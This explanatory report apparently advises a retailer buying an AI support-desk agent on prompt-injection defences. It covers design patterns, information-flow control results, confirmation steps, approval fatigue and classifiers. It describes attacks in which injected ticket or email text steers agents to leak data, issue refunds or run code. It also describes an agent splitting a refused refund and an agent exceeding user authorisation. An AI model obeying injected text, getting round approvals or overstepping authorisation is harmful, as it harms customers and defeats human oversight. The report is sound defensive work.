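Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a group from universities and companies including Google and IBM, describe six design patterns for building such products. The patterns apply, to varying degrees, the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences.

| Pattern | How it works | What it leaves open |
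|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives their results | The user's text can still affect which listed action runs |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Outside text can change the values, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without harmful tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A document can falsify the answer about itself |
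| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another without tools reads untrusted text | The text that the second model produces can still be misleading |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program in advance, and the program handles the data | Outside text can change the content that passes through the program |
| Context minimisation | The product removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | The request can still affect the action that runs before then |

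A retailer could use an action selector for simple requests. A customer who asks about a parcel would get a link to their last order, and the model would never read the order data or anything a stranger wrote there. But the product would refuse any reasonable request that its developers hadn't thought of.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect plan-then-execute to make an email assistant only slightly less useful, because the content of emails should rarely decide which actions the assistant takes. They give no completion rates to support this. They also show how an attacker could misuse the planned actions. If the user asks the assistant to answer the attacker's email, the plan already includes a search and a reply, so an injected instruction could make the assistant search for extra information and hide it in the reply.

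CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, uses the code-then-execute pattern. If a user asks such an agent to send today's schedule to their boss, the model first writes a short program that reads the calendar, has another model format the entries, and emails the result to the boss's address. An injected instruction in a calendar entry can still change the contents of the email, but it can't add a recipient or a further step, because the program already exists.

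### FIDES and the measured cost

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) measured the drawbacks of this kind of protection in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. Their system, FIDES, labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who could read both may read it. For example, if Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of the two.

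Ordinary code checks these labels before each tool call. It can require that no untrusted data influenced a consequential action, and that everyone who receives a message is allowed to read it. After an ordinary agent reads one stranger's email, everything it does next counts as untrusted, so these checks would soon make it useless.

FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted text in variables. The main model receives only a variable's name, which it can pass to a tool. A separate model without tools processes the text, for example to summarise it. This separate model can also give the main model a yes-or-no answer about the text, since one word leaves almost no room for an injected instruction. Costa and colleagues did not test these restricted answers.

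The tests ran the system with OpenAI's GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a public set of 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals. The table gives the share of user tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
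| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four settings, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks without checks and 42% with them, while FIDES completed 50% with them. FIDES therefore recovered only 8 of the 42 percentage points lost to the checks. It did better with a stronger model, completing 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1. These models date from 2024, so the checks might reduce task completion less in a current product.

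The security gain was much clearer. The ordinary agent carried out 152 injected attacks without checks, and neither agent carried out any with them. Costa and colleagues arrived at these zero counts after reviewing the benchmark's scores by hand, and they didn't count attacks that only altered text. They had also labelled every data field used in the test attacks as untrusted. In a real product, someone has to choose the labels without knowing the attacks, and a field wrongly marked as trusted would let an attack through.

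FIDES doesn't stop an attacker from learning information by watching which tools the agent calls and in what order. Radware's attack on ChatGPT used this kind of leak. Costa and colleagues also assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy, which a buyer can't assume when another company wrote them.

Many of the banking tasks failed because the checks worked as intended. These tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, such as making a payment. FIDES can't distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one, so it blocks the payment in both cases. A company that wants such a task done must either trust the file or have a person decide whether to pay.

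## Which actions should wait for the user's confirmation

Even with narrow permissions, the retailer's assistant can send a misleading email or refund an order it shouldn't. Confirmation, a person's approval of one action before it runs, can catch some of these mistakes. But it takes an employee's time, so the retailer has to decide which of the seven actions should require confirmation.

### Six tests for sorting actions

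OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, which covers an early browser agent, sorted actions by how much they could harm the user or others and how easily someone could reverse the result. An agent that buys the wrong shoes annoys its user, so OpenAI required safeguards before a purchase. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies add likelihood. This is hard to estimate for prompt injection, because an attacker who finds an action worth triggering will keep trying to trigger it. A buyer can ask six questions about each action instead:

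1. How much harm could it do at worst?
2. Could someone reverse it, and would they notice in time?
3. Does it send data or money out of the company?
4. Does it change who has access to something?
5. Does it affect people outside the company?
6. Has the model read untrusted content, meaning text that an outsider could have written or altered?

The harm from a refund depends on the largest amount the code allows, not the average refund. It is also easy to overestimate how reversible an action is. UT Austin's teaching slides, *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, point out that recovery tools can restore files but cannot undo a disclosure of private information. A reversal can also come too late. An employee can restore a customer's old email address in seconds, but an attacker may already have reset the password and taken over the account.

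Access needs its own question because changing the email address on an account can lock the customer out, even though the change moves no money, discloses nothing, and looks on screen like a correction to a contact record. Effects on outsiders matter because a customer who loses an account had no say in the risk, whereas a retailer can choose to risk its own money.

After the model reads untrusted content, whoever wrote that content may have chosen the model's next action, although the action itself is no more harmful than before. If an employee asks for a customer's past tickets and the assistant has read nothing else, the employee's request caused the search. If the assistant has already read a stranger's ticket, an instruction in that ticket may have caused the same search. This ordinary search becomes risky because its results enter a context that already contains the attacker's text.

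Nearly every task at a support desk starts with a stranger's ticket, so this question doesn't help rank the seven actions, but it does raise the standard for all of them. It's more useful in a product where only some tasks involve outside text, because code can let an action run without approval until the session has read outside text, such as an email.

A buyer shouldn't apply the rule about outside text too literally. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, which covers an agent that works in the user's browser, prohibits carrying out instructions from emails or web content. A support assistant under that rule could do almost nothing, because customers make their requests by email. OpenAI's advice is easier to adapt. It tells developers to treat third-party content as potentially malicious and never as permission by itself. A customer's ticket can therefore lead the assistant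 to propose a refund, but permission has to come from the retailer's rules or an employee.

### Where the published lists agree and differ

The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance represents the Five Eyes, an alliance of five English-speaking countries that share intelligence. The guidance recommends human approval where an error could cause serious harm, such as system resets, network egress (data leaving a network) and deletion of critical records. It also recommends quarantining any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. In one of its scenarios, a company gives an agent broad write access to install security patches, and a malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, and the company loses the logs it would need to investigate.

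AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* advises companies that build agents to adopt a baseline in which read-only operations run without approval, low-risk changes need one reviewer, and financial transactions, data deletion and external communications need stricter approval.

OpenAI uses three levels of user involvement. The user has to take over for the last step of a password change or to get past a browser's safety warning. The agent asks immediately before it deletes data, sends a message or confirms a payment. For some other actions, such as logging in to a site or uploading a file, permission in the user's original request is enough. OpenAI's *Computer use*, an earlier version of the guide written for GPT-5.4, has the same three lists of actions.

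Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* describes a similar browser agent. The table compares the five organisations on the actions most relevant to a business product.

| Action | Australian Signals Directorate | AWS | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay or move money | Approval if high-impact | Stricter approval | Ask just before | Prohibited | May ask the user to take over |
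| Delete data | Approval for critical records | Stricter approval | Ask just before | Permanent deletion prohibited | Aims to ask before changing data |
| Send a message | Approval for network egress | Stricter approval | Ask just before | Depends on the mode | Aims to ask |
| Change access rights | Agents may not change their own | Not named | Ask just before | Ask in every mode | Not named |
| Enter sensitive data on a website | Approval for network egress | Not named | Ask, unless the user approved that specific use | Ask in every mode | Aims to ask before submitting a form |

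All five restrict payments and deletions. OpenAI and Google also agree that the agent should do the safe preparation first and stop just before the risky step. Google's developer documentation, *Computer use*, gives a sample instruction for this. An agent asked to send money fills in the recipient and the amount, then asks the user before clicking "Send".

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google disagree most about which actions an agent should never take. Anthropic prohibits purchases, OpenAI allows them after a confirmation, and Google may hand the final payment to the user. The retailer can't simply copy a browser agent's list, because its own assistant can refund only the retailer's orders, and code can limit those refunds more tightly than it can limit a browser agent's purchases from any shop on the web.

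Google and OpenAI also differ in smaller ways that would change how often a user is asked to confirm an action. Google's sample instruction has the agent ask before it accepts a cookie banner, saves a file or logs in to any account. OpenAI lets the user give permission for logins and uploads in advance.

The Australian Signals Directorate and AWS also differ on whether models can approve actions. The Directorate suggests having several AI agents approve moderate-stakes actions and adding a person for high-stakes ones. AWS warns against relying on a model to classify an action's risk if that model has read the same untrusted content, because the content could influence the classification. The same objection would apply if the approving agents had all read the attacker's ticket.

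The Five Eyes agencies are the most cautious overall. They advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, so even an assistant that asks before each refund may go further than they recommend. They suggest OWASP's material for threat modelling, but caution that its 2025 list for language-model applications, which contains the entry on excessive agency, focuses on model weaknesses and may miss attacks specific to agents.

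A model maker's list doesn't show which actions a vendor's product will ask users to confirm. Google lets developers disable built-in safety policies, including one on data modification, and its prompt injection detection is off by default. AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function* recommends confirmation as a safeguard against prompt injection, but the developer chooses which actions require it.

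### Outcomes for the seven support-desk actions

In the browser products, the user who sets the task also approves its risky steps. At a support desk, that user may be the attacker, and a dishonest ticket author will confirm a refund if the assistant asks. AWS notes that the confirmation built into its agent service suits cases where the end user is also the approver, and describes other designs for separate reviewers. The retailer needs one of those designs, with an employee as the reviewer.

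AWS also advises pausing only where human judgment changes the outcome. An employee can check a refund against the order, but can't tell by looking at a web address whether a string in it encodes someone's phone number. Where the reviewer can't judge, the retailer should restrict the action in code or leave it out.

The outcomes below assume that the product verifies who opened the ticket and that code limits each search to that customer's tickets.

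| Action | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Search past tickets | Run freely | It changes nothing and retrieves only the customer's own correspondence |
| Draft a reply | Run with a log and an undo | An employee can discard the draft, and the log shows which ticket led to it |
| Send a reply | Ask first | The message leaves the company and nobody can reliably recall it |
| Open a link | Do not offer | The address can carry data out, and an employee can't judge it by looking |
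| Issue a refund | Ask first | The retailer may not get the money back, but an employee can check the order |
| Change a customer's email address | Do not offer | It can hand over the account, and most customers can make the change themselves after logging in |
| Export the ticket list | Do not offer | No customer's request needs it, and one mistake would expose every customer |

If the vendor can't limit searches to one customer, approving each search won't help much, because a search for a name looks the same whoever prompted it. In that case, the retailer should switch search off whenever a ticket starts the task. Even when searches are limited to one customer, they should leave out any internal notes employees have written in that customer's tickets.

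Saving a draft is a low-risk change, for which AWS would require a reviewer. Here the employee already reads the draft before sending it, so approving that step too would add nothing, provided the draft screen doesn't load outside images.

Changing an email address deserves the same caution as changing a password, which OpenAI's policy leaves to the user. A customer who has lost access to the old address will need an employee to verify them some other way. Leaving out the export causes less inconvenience, because an employee who needs the file can create it without the assistant.

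### Opening a link

Opening a link looks like reading, which AWS's baseline allows without approval, but the Australian Signals Directorate's list would require approval for it as network egress. Under OpenAI's rule, visiting an address that contains sensitive data counts as transmitting that data, so the agent should ask first unless the user has already given specific consent. OpenAI's rule describes the risk most accurately, but applying it requires recognising the data in the address, and an attacker can disguise that data.

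*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a check in which ordinary code blocks any web address written by the model unless it is known and public. This check doesn't depend on recognising sensitive data. Some data could still get out, because Radware leaked data from ChatGPT through the choice and order of permitted addresses.

The page can also contain more injected instructions. Chrome's design separates sites the agent may only read from sites where it may also click and type, but the first version tracked only the second group.

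The retailer can use a stricter rule because its assistant needs to open very few web pages. When a customer asks about a late parcel, code can take the tracking number from the order record and build the web address for the courier's page. This narrower action could run without confirmation because the model never writes the address. The drawback is that an employee has to open a customer's photo on a file-sharing site or look up a manufacturer's warranty terms.

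### Replying in an existing thread

A reply can leak data even though its recipient is already part of the conversation. In an attack through a ticket, that recipient is the attacker, and a reply would deliver whatever the assistant had found. The customer may also have copied other people into the thread. The AWS, OpenAI and Google lists contain no exception for existing threads.

Code can remove some of this risk by sending replies only to the verified address on the customer's account. Limiting what the assistant can search keeps other customers' data out of the message. But an injected instruction could still make the assistant promise a free replacement, and the customer might try to hold the retailer to it.

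The retailer could send some replies without approval if the model only selects a template and code fills in facts such as the dispatch date. No text written by the model would then leave the company. Any reply the model writes itself should wait for an employee's approval. A vendor may offer to hold each message for a few minutes so that someone can cancel it, but this works only if an employee is watching the queue.

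### Many small refunds

Suppose the retailer lets the assistant issue refunds of up to £10 without confirmation. An attacker who triggers 300 refunds of £9 takes £2,700 without reaching the threshold. A per-refund threshold can't prevent this, so the retailer also needs a limit on the total.

OpenAI advises developers to set limits on steps, time or cost. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends rate limits to disrupt malicious workflows, and AWS treats the frequency of requests as a sign of risk. This advice is general, so the retailer has to choose its own amounts. Code could add up the automatic refunds from the past 24 hours and send an employee any refund that would take the total above £200. The most the retailer could lose between reviews is the daily limit multiplied by the number of days between them, which is £1,400 (7 × £200) if reviews are weekly.

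The total should cover a moving 24-hour period. If it reset at midnight, an attacker could take £200 just before and another £200 just after. The payment system should keep the count, because an attacker can spread refunds over many tickets and sessions. Someone could also use up the company-wide limit on purpose and leave genuine customers waiting for an employee. A limit for each customer, perhaps one automatic refund a month, makes this harder. With both limits in place, the retailer could reasonably log small refunds and let them run without confirmation. It can't reliably reverse them, but it would know the most it could lose.

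Data access also needs a limit on the total retrieved, because a hundred searches that each return one ticket can disclose as much as an export of a hundred tickets.

### A harmless action that completes a harmful sequence

With broad permissions, the assistant might search another customer's tickets, put a phone number from them into a draft, and send the draft to the attacker. Each action could pass if the retailer judged it separately, because the search changes nothing, an employee could delete the draft, and the reply may read like a polite answer. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may chain actions in unexpected sequences and turn minor errors into major problems.

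The retailer can decide how to handle an action based on what has already happened in the session. For example, code could block a reply once the assistant has read a record that doesn't belong to the recipient. UT Austin advises checking for the three conditions of the lethal trifecta before a task starts, rather than when an approval request appears. By the time the employee sees a request to send the reply, the private data and the attacker's text are already in the same context.

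If the retailer relies on approval, the approval request has to show how the assistant arrived at the action. AWS recommends giving reviewers the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the possible consequences. In this case, the most useful fact would be that the phone number came from another customer's ticket. OpenAI allows one confirmation to cover several risky actions if they are imminent and well defined, but not if later steps are still unclear.

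Chrome uses a separate model to check each proposed action against the user's goal. As Parker explains, this model receives only a description of the action, so text on a web page can't influence it directly. But the model also has less context, so it is probably worse at recognising a harmful sequence of plausible actions.

A sequence of actions can continue after a session ends, as when the assistant saves a misleading draft today and an employee sends it tomorrow. A rule that covers only one session would miss this, so the product has to store each draft's sources with the draft.

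### The case against asking more often

Suppose the retailer gets 1,000 tickets a day, the assistant takes four actions on each, and an employee spends 20 seconds on each approval. Approving everything would take about 22 hours of work a day, or roughly three full-time employees. If the assistant asked only about free-text replies and larger refunds, it might make 400 requests a day. At 30 seconds each, those would take a little over three hours. These figures are invented, but a buyer can replace them with figures from its own trial.

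Customers also wait longer, possibly until morning if a request arrives at night. AWS warns that an agent can stall indefinitely if no reviewer is available. It recommends a time limit, a way to reach another reviewer, and a safe fallback, usually blocking the action. To judge a free-text reply properly, an employee also has to read the ticket and check the order, which is much of the work the retailer hoped to save through automation.

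AWS adds that when people have to review every action, they start approving requests without checking them carefully. By default, the retailer should therefore narrow an action until it can run safely without confirmation, and ask for confirmation only when that isn't possible and an employee can judge the request. If there are still too many requests, the retailer should offer fewer actions rather than let the risky ones run unchecked. This fits the Five Eyes agencies' advice to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

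For routine work, the retailer can also approve a narrow set of actions once, such as sending a standard return label for orders under £30. AWS accepts these standing approvals if each covers a specific command, resource or set of values, and if the retailer can review and revoke it. It rejects an approval that covers every future action of one type. High-risk actions should not qualify for standing approval, or should need regular reconfirmation.

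### The case against leaving the choice to the user

Users often know more about a task than the vendor does, which is a reason to let them decide how often the agent asks for confirmation. Users of Claude in Chrome can have Claude ask before each action, review its own actions and ask when needed, or skip approvals entirely. The second option is the default in the newer side panel. For work with real consequences, such as payments or messages sent in the user's name, Anthropic advises users to watch closely or consider approving each action.

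Turning confirmations off is harder to justify in a company, because the employee gets through the queue faster but a customer may suffer the harm. Google tells users that monitoring tasks is the most important protection and that they are responsible for the agent's actions, including its mistakes. A user who monitors the agent carefully may notice a strange action but still can't see the hidden instruction that caused it.

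Anthropic says that Claude doesn't pause to ask in the mode that skips approvals. But in the same guide, it lists three actions that need explicit permission in every mode: changing permission settings, granting authorisations and entering potentially sensitive information on a website. A buyer would have to test whether Claude still asks about these when the user has chosen to skip approvals.

The Australian Signals Directorate says designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs approval. The retailer's administrator should therefore set the minimum required confirmations, starting from safe vendor defaults. Employees should be able to add confirmations for themselves but not remove required ones. Experienced employees will sometimes wait for unnecessary approvals, but the administrator can reduce this with standing approvals for narrow, low-risk actions.

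## How a confirmation step works and when it stops protecting

The retailer has decided that an employee must approve larger refunds and any reply the model writes itself. A badly built product might show the employee one amount and pay another, let the model decide whether to ask for approval, or ask the customer who wrote the ticket to approve the action. Even a well-built confirmation step depends on the employee reading the request.

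### From proposal to logged action

Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, and the assistant proposes a refund of £140. So far the model has only produced text that names the refund tool, an order number, an amount and a payment card, and no money moves until program code runs the tool.

Code outside the model compares the proposal with a policy, then runs the action, refuses it or sends it to a person. Here the code confirms that the order belongs to this customer and that £140 is no more than the price paid, but the amount is above the limit for automatic refunds, so it sends the proposal to an employee. AWS advises using fixed rules for this decision. A language model may also assess the risk, but the rules determine the outcome.

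The employee then sees the order, the exact amount and the card that will receive the money. For an email, they see every recipient and the whole text. The screen should take these values from the call that will run, because the ticket may have influenced the model's description of that call. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that uninformative approval requests played a part in 31. These requests showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a command that runs an installation script looks routine, but the script could do almost anything. A support-desk request that shows only "update order 5512" would have the same defect.

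*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that approval requests should also show whether the user could recover from the action. Attackers may try to influence what the reviewer sees, so the screen should keep text from the ticket visibly separate from the values that code supplies.

The employee's approval covers only the values on the screen. The safest design stores the proposed call and runs the stored copy after the employee clicks, so the model cannot rewrite it. If the amount or the card changes, the code treats the call as a new proposal. An approval should also work only once and expire soon, because a colleague may refund the same order in the meantime.

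Finally, the payment system issues the refund and the product logs it. AWS's list of what to log includes the reviewer's identity, the times of the request and the answer, the action, the decision, and any escalation. The Australian Signals Directorate advises denying agents write access to logs. Otherwise, an attacker who steers the assistant might also get it to alter the record.

### Enforced and model-decided confirmation

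The kettle refund used enforced confirmation, meaning that ordinary program code required the approval and the model could not skip it. With model-decided confirmation, the developer gives the model an instruction such as "ask before issuing a large refund", and the product asks only when the model judges that it should. The employee may see the same dialog box in both designs. But unlike a fixed rule, the model's judgment can be affected by a stranger's ticket.

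This is why the Five Eyes agencies want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when an action needs approval. They also advise checking regularly whether an agent can bypass its human approval process. Questions the model chooses to ask are still useful alongside enforced ones. If a customer who ordered two kettles reports that one broke, there may be no rule for the case, but the model can ask which one.

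Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for building agents, can enforce confirmation for functions the developer chooses. When the model selects one of these functions, Bedrock sends its name and values to the developer's application, and the function runs only if Bedrock receives the answer "CONFIRM". AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* describes a leave-booking assistant that looks up an employee's remaining days without confirmation but needs it to book, change or cancel leave.

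The developer still has to choose which functions require approval, design the confirmation screen and decide what happens when nobody answers. It is easy to overlook a function that needs approval. If a developer protects "issue refund" but not an "adjust order" function that can also return money, the model can return money through the second function without approval.

Bedrock also has a return of control option, in which the developer's application runs the action itself and can let the user edit the values first. AWS describes an employee who has five days of leave left and asks for three. The agent checks the balance and returns control, and the employee then changes the request to 100 days. The agent has already done its check, so the application has to catch the error. Any product that lets a reviewer edit a proposal needs to repeat its policy check after the edit.

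Many AI products connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. According to Zuplo, a company that sells software for managing such connections, a person should always be able to deny a tool call under the July 2026 version. IntuitionLabs' *MCP Server Permissions Architecture* (2026) describes this as guidance and notes that authorisation isn't mandatory in MCP either. The developer therefore decides whether to build an approval step, which tools it covers and who responds to it, so a vendor's statement that its product "supports MCP" doesn't establish that a person approves its tool calls.

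The new version also lets a tool pause during an action to request input, such as a confirmation. TinyFish's *The protocol learned to stop and ask* explains that the action resumes when the request is sent again, and that developers have to prevent the second request from repeating work already done. Otherwise, a refund tool could issue the same refund twice.

MCP no longer keeps sessions, either. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) tells developers to carry information between calls by passing an identifier as an ordinary tool argument. Because the model can supply such arguments, the refund tool should check its own records for an employee's approval of that exact refund rather than accept an identifier as proof.

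### Who has to be asked

In AWS's leave example, the employee who asks for leave also confirms it, which is reasonable because the confirmation is meant to catch a mistyped date or a misunderstanding. At the support desk, asking the customer to confirm can also catch an honest mistake, such as the wrong order number, but only an employee's confirmation can guard against an injection written by the customer.

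That employee needs access to the order record. Without it, they can compare the request only with the ticket, which the attacker wrote. The employee also has to answer on a screen where they have signed in. If the product accepts the word "approved" in an email or a ticket comment as permission, anyone may have written it.

If an assistant on a scheduled run proposes a large refund at 3 a.m., nobody is there to confirm it, so the product can hold the request until morning or refuse it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a mode in which a classifier blocks risky actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the product hands control to the user, or ends the run if there isn't one.

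A scheduled mode is dangerous if it treats silence as consent or runs with confirmations off. A product may ask for confirmation correctly when an employee is watching and still do either of these at night, so a buyer needs to know how it behaves in both situations. Holding requests until an employee arrives also has a drawback, because someone who finds 150 of them waiting will probably not read each one carefully. The retailer could limit night runs to searching and drafting, which need no approval.

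### Asking first and telling afterwards

Some products tell the user about a risky action without waiting for an answer. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes Manus, an agent that can connect to a user's Gmail account. Manus had a safeguard that recognised hidden instructions in emails and notified the owner. When Salt Labs researchers sent an email with such an instruction, the safeguard interrupted the agent before it acted.

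The researchers then sent a disguised version. Manus decoded it, ran the code inside, and notified the owner only afterwards. The researchers' code was harmless, but a real attacker's code would have finished running before the owner read the warning. Salt Labs says the flaw can no longer be exploited.

A notice afterwards is enough for a draft, but with a refund or an email, the retailer learns of a problem only after it has happened. Vendors may describe both notices and confirmation steps as "human oversight", so the buyer should ask whether the action waits for an answer.

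### How carefully people read approval requests

Most of the evidence on human attention comes from coding agents, which ask developers for permission to run commands or change files. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of these requests, and later reported 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a careful user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks. That suggests they pay more attention to plans, although they may also reject a safe plan because they want the work done differently.

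Anthropic also ran an experiment on attention, for which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

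The testers may have been less careful because they had no code of their own to lose, and Anthropic published the result to support its automatic alternative. The testers who reached 50 requests may also have clicked quickly from the start, which could explain part of the drop over a session. The result is still a warning for the retailer, because an employee who spends 30 seconds on each request reaches the fiftieth after 25 minutes.

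Asking less often doesn't necessarily make people more careful. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested a design in which users wrote rules in advance for what an agent could do, including which actions it should ask about. Under these rules, agents carried out 148 actions that went beyond the task. Users had approved 133 of them when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically. This design produced fewer requests about such actions than the other designs tested, but users approved more of them. It also blocked less overreach than case-by-case approval. The comparison is imperfect because users who wrote rules saw requests only for actions they had chosen to be asked about.

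Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. This may be because they use agents more, but the result doesn't support the idea that awareness training solves the problem. The data are self-reported, and the sample isn't representative.

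Research on security warnings found similar behaviour before AI agents existed. Wu and colleagues cite studies showing that people pay less attention to a warning as it repeats, and that displaying a permission request doesn't ensure that users understand it. These studies were mostly about other software, so they don't measure how strong the habit is with agents.

None of this evidence covers customer-service staff approving refunds. They may do better than the testers, because comparing a refund with an order is easier than predicting what a command will do. But they also see far more requests that look alike. AWS recommends reviewing approval records periodically for signs of fatigue. The retailer could start with how long each employee takes to approve a refund, since two seconds is too short to check one for £140.

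### Standing approvals

Many approval dialogs offer a button such as "always allow" next to the one that approves a single action. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports that two coding agents, Copilot CLI and OpenAI's Codex, distinguish approval of one action from approval that lasts for the session or longer. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had chosen "don't ask again" for commands or used a mode that bypasses approvals, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, automatic approval played a part in 80 of the 290 reports.

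AWS points out that with a standing approval, a person makes the decision when granting permission rather than when the action happens. An employee who clicks "always allow refunds" is deciding about tickets that nobody has written yet. AWS recommends narrow limits, which leave the employee less to predict. Allowing all refunds lets an attacker choose the amount and the ticket.

A standing approval can also allow more than it appears to. Many Claude Code users had created rules that let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost any command. Claude Code's auto mode ignores such rules. At the support desk, "always allow ticket updates" would be just as risky if the same function could change a customer's email address. The retailer therefore needs a list of current standing approvals, showing who granted each one and what its code permits.

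### Ways to ask less often

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys how products request approval. Some, including Codex, let an agent work freely inside a sandbox and request approval only when an action would cross its boundary. This suits programming, where most of the work can stay inside the sandbox. The retailer's assistant could read attachments and calculate refunds in a sandbox, but paying a refund or sending an email always crosses the boundary.

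An undo function can replace some approvals. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent edit files in the user's project without a classifier check, because the user can review the edits through version control, which keeps earlier copies. Developers seem to value being able to undo changes. When Wu and colleagues asked what would make them grant more autonomy, more than half of the responses were requests for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible.

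A product can also ask the user to approve a whole plan at once. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people may read plans more carefully than single requests. The retailer could use this for refunds after a product recall, with an employee approving the list of orders and amounts. Code then has to restrict the agent to that list, because text the agent reads later could still change a value.

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval requests with a classifier, a separate model that blocks actions it judges dangerous. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the content of files and web pages, so neither can influence it directly. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, it blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six commands that it allowed, so combining the two would have blocked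 943.

Results on real mistakes were worse. An earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems a company's customers depend on).

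Anthropic also reports that none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded with auto mode on. But only 0.09% succeeded against the same models with no approvals or classifier, so this test is weak evidence of how much protection the classifier adds.

The design may also work badly at a support desk. The classifier uses the user's messages to judge what the user wants. If a vendor's product passes each ticket to the classifier as a user message, an attacker who writes a ticket can influence that judgment. The retailer should ask whether the vendor's classifier treats tickets as user requests or as untrusted content.

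An agent may try another route after a classifier or a person refuses an action. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to do this, which helps when the alternative is harmless. But if an employee refuses a refund of £140, the assistant shouldn't be able to propose two of £70. The product needs to connect the new proposals to the refusal, for example by sending any further refund request on that order to the same employee.

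### Measuring how often an agent has to ask

Information-flow rules, such as those in FIDES, reduce approvals by tracking which data came from untrusted sources. An action can run without approval if the labels show that no untrusted text influenced it, or that everyone who will receive the data is allowed to read it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Microsoft researchers, measured how many approvals this eliminates.

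They use two measures. Human-in-the-loop load is the total number of approvals an agent needs across the tasks it completes. TCR@k is the task completion rate when the agent may ask at most *k* times per task:

TCR@k = tasks completed with at most *k* approvals ÷ all tasks

TCR@0 is therefore the share of tasks the agent completes without asking anyone. Earlier evaluations compared this figure for protected agents with the completion rate of unprotected agents, which could take any action without approval. Kolluri and colleagues consider this comparison unfair, because a company that relies on approvals would have to approve the unprotected agents' actions too.

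The table shows results for OpenAI's o3-mini on AgentDojo, the set of tasks also used to test FIDES. The ordinary agent needs approval for every consequential action. The other agents need it only when an action fails the label check. Prudentia is the researchers' new agent, built on FIDES.

| Agent | Approvals needed in total | Tasks completed without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 48.2 | 24.3% |
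| Ordinary agent with label checks | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

The totals are averages over five runs, and Prudentia's is calculated from the 2.9-fold reduction that Kolluri and colleagues report. Label checks alone removed about a third of the approvals without reducing the number of completed tasks. Prudentia's advantage over FIDES was larger with another model, o4-mini. It needed 19.2 approvals to FIDES's 36.8, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

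Prudentia's model receives the policies and labels, so it can plan around them. It has to justify reading untrusted text before reading it, and it can ask the user to endorse a whole document as trusted. If an email lists ten tasks that each require a consequential action, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions separately. But if the email is malicious, endorsing it removes the check from every action it leads to.

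On WASP, a test in which agents use simulated websites, Prudentia needed no approvals and blocked every attack. The ordinary agent needed an average of one to nearly four approvals per task. But the only tasks were posting a comment and upvoting a post, and the agent could do both without reading what strangers had written.

These security results depend on people answering approval requests correctly. Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person would stop any harmful action that reaches them, but 86% of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command. Kolluri and colleagues also assume that labels are correct and tools are trustworthy, and their rules don't catch a model's ordinary mistakes, such as misreading an order number. The strongest result is for actions that can run without approval, because their safety doesn't depend on anyone's attention.

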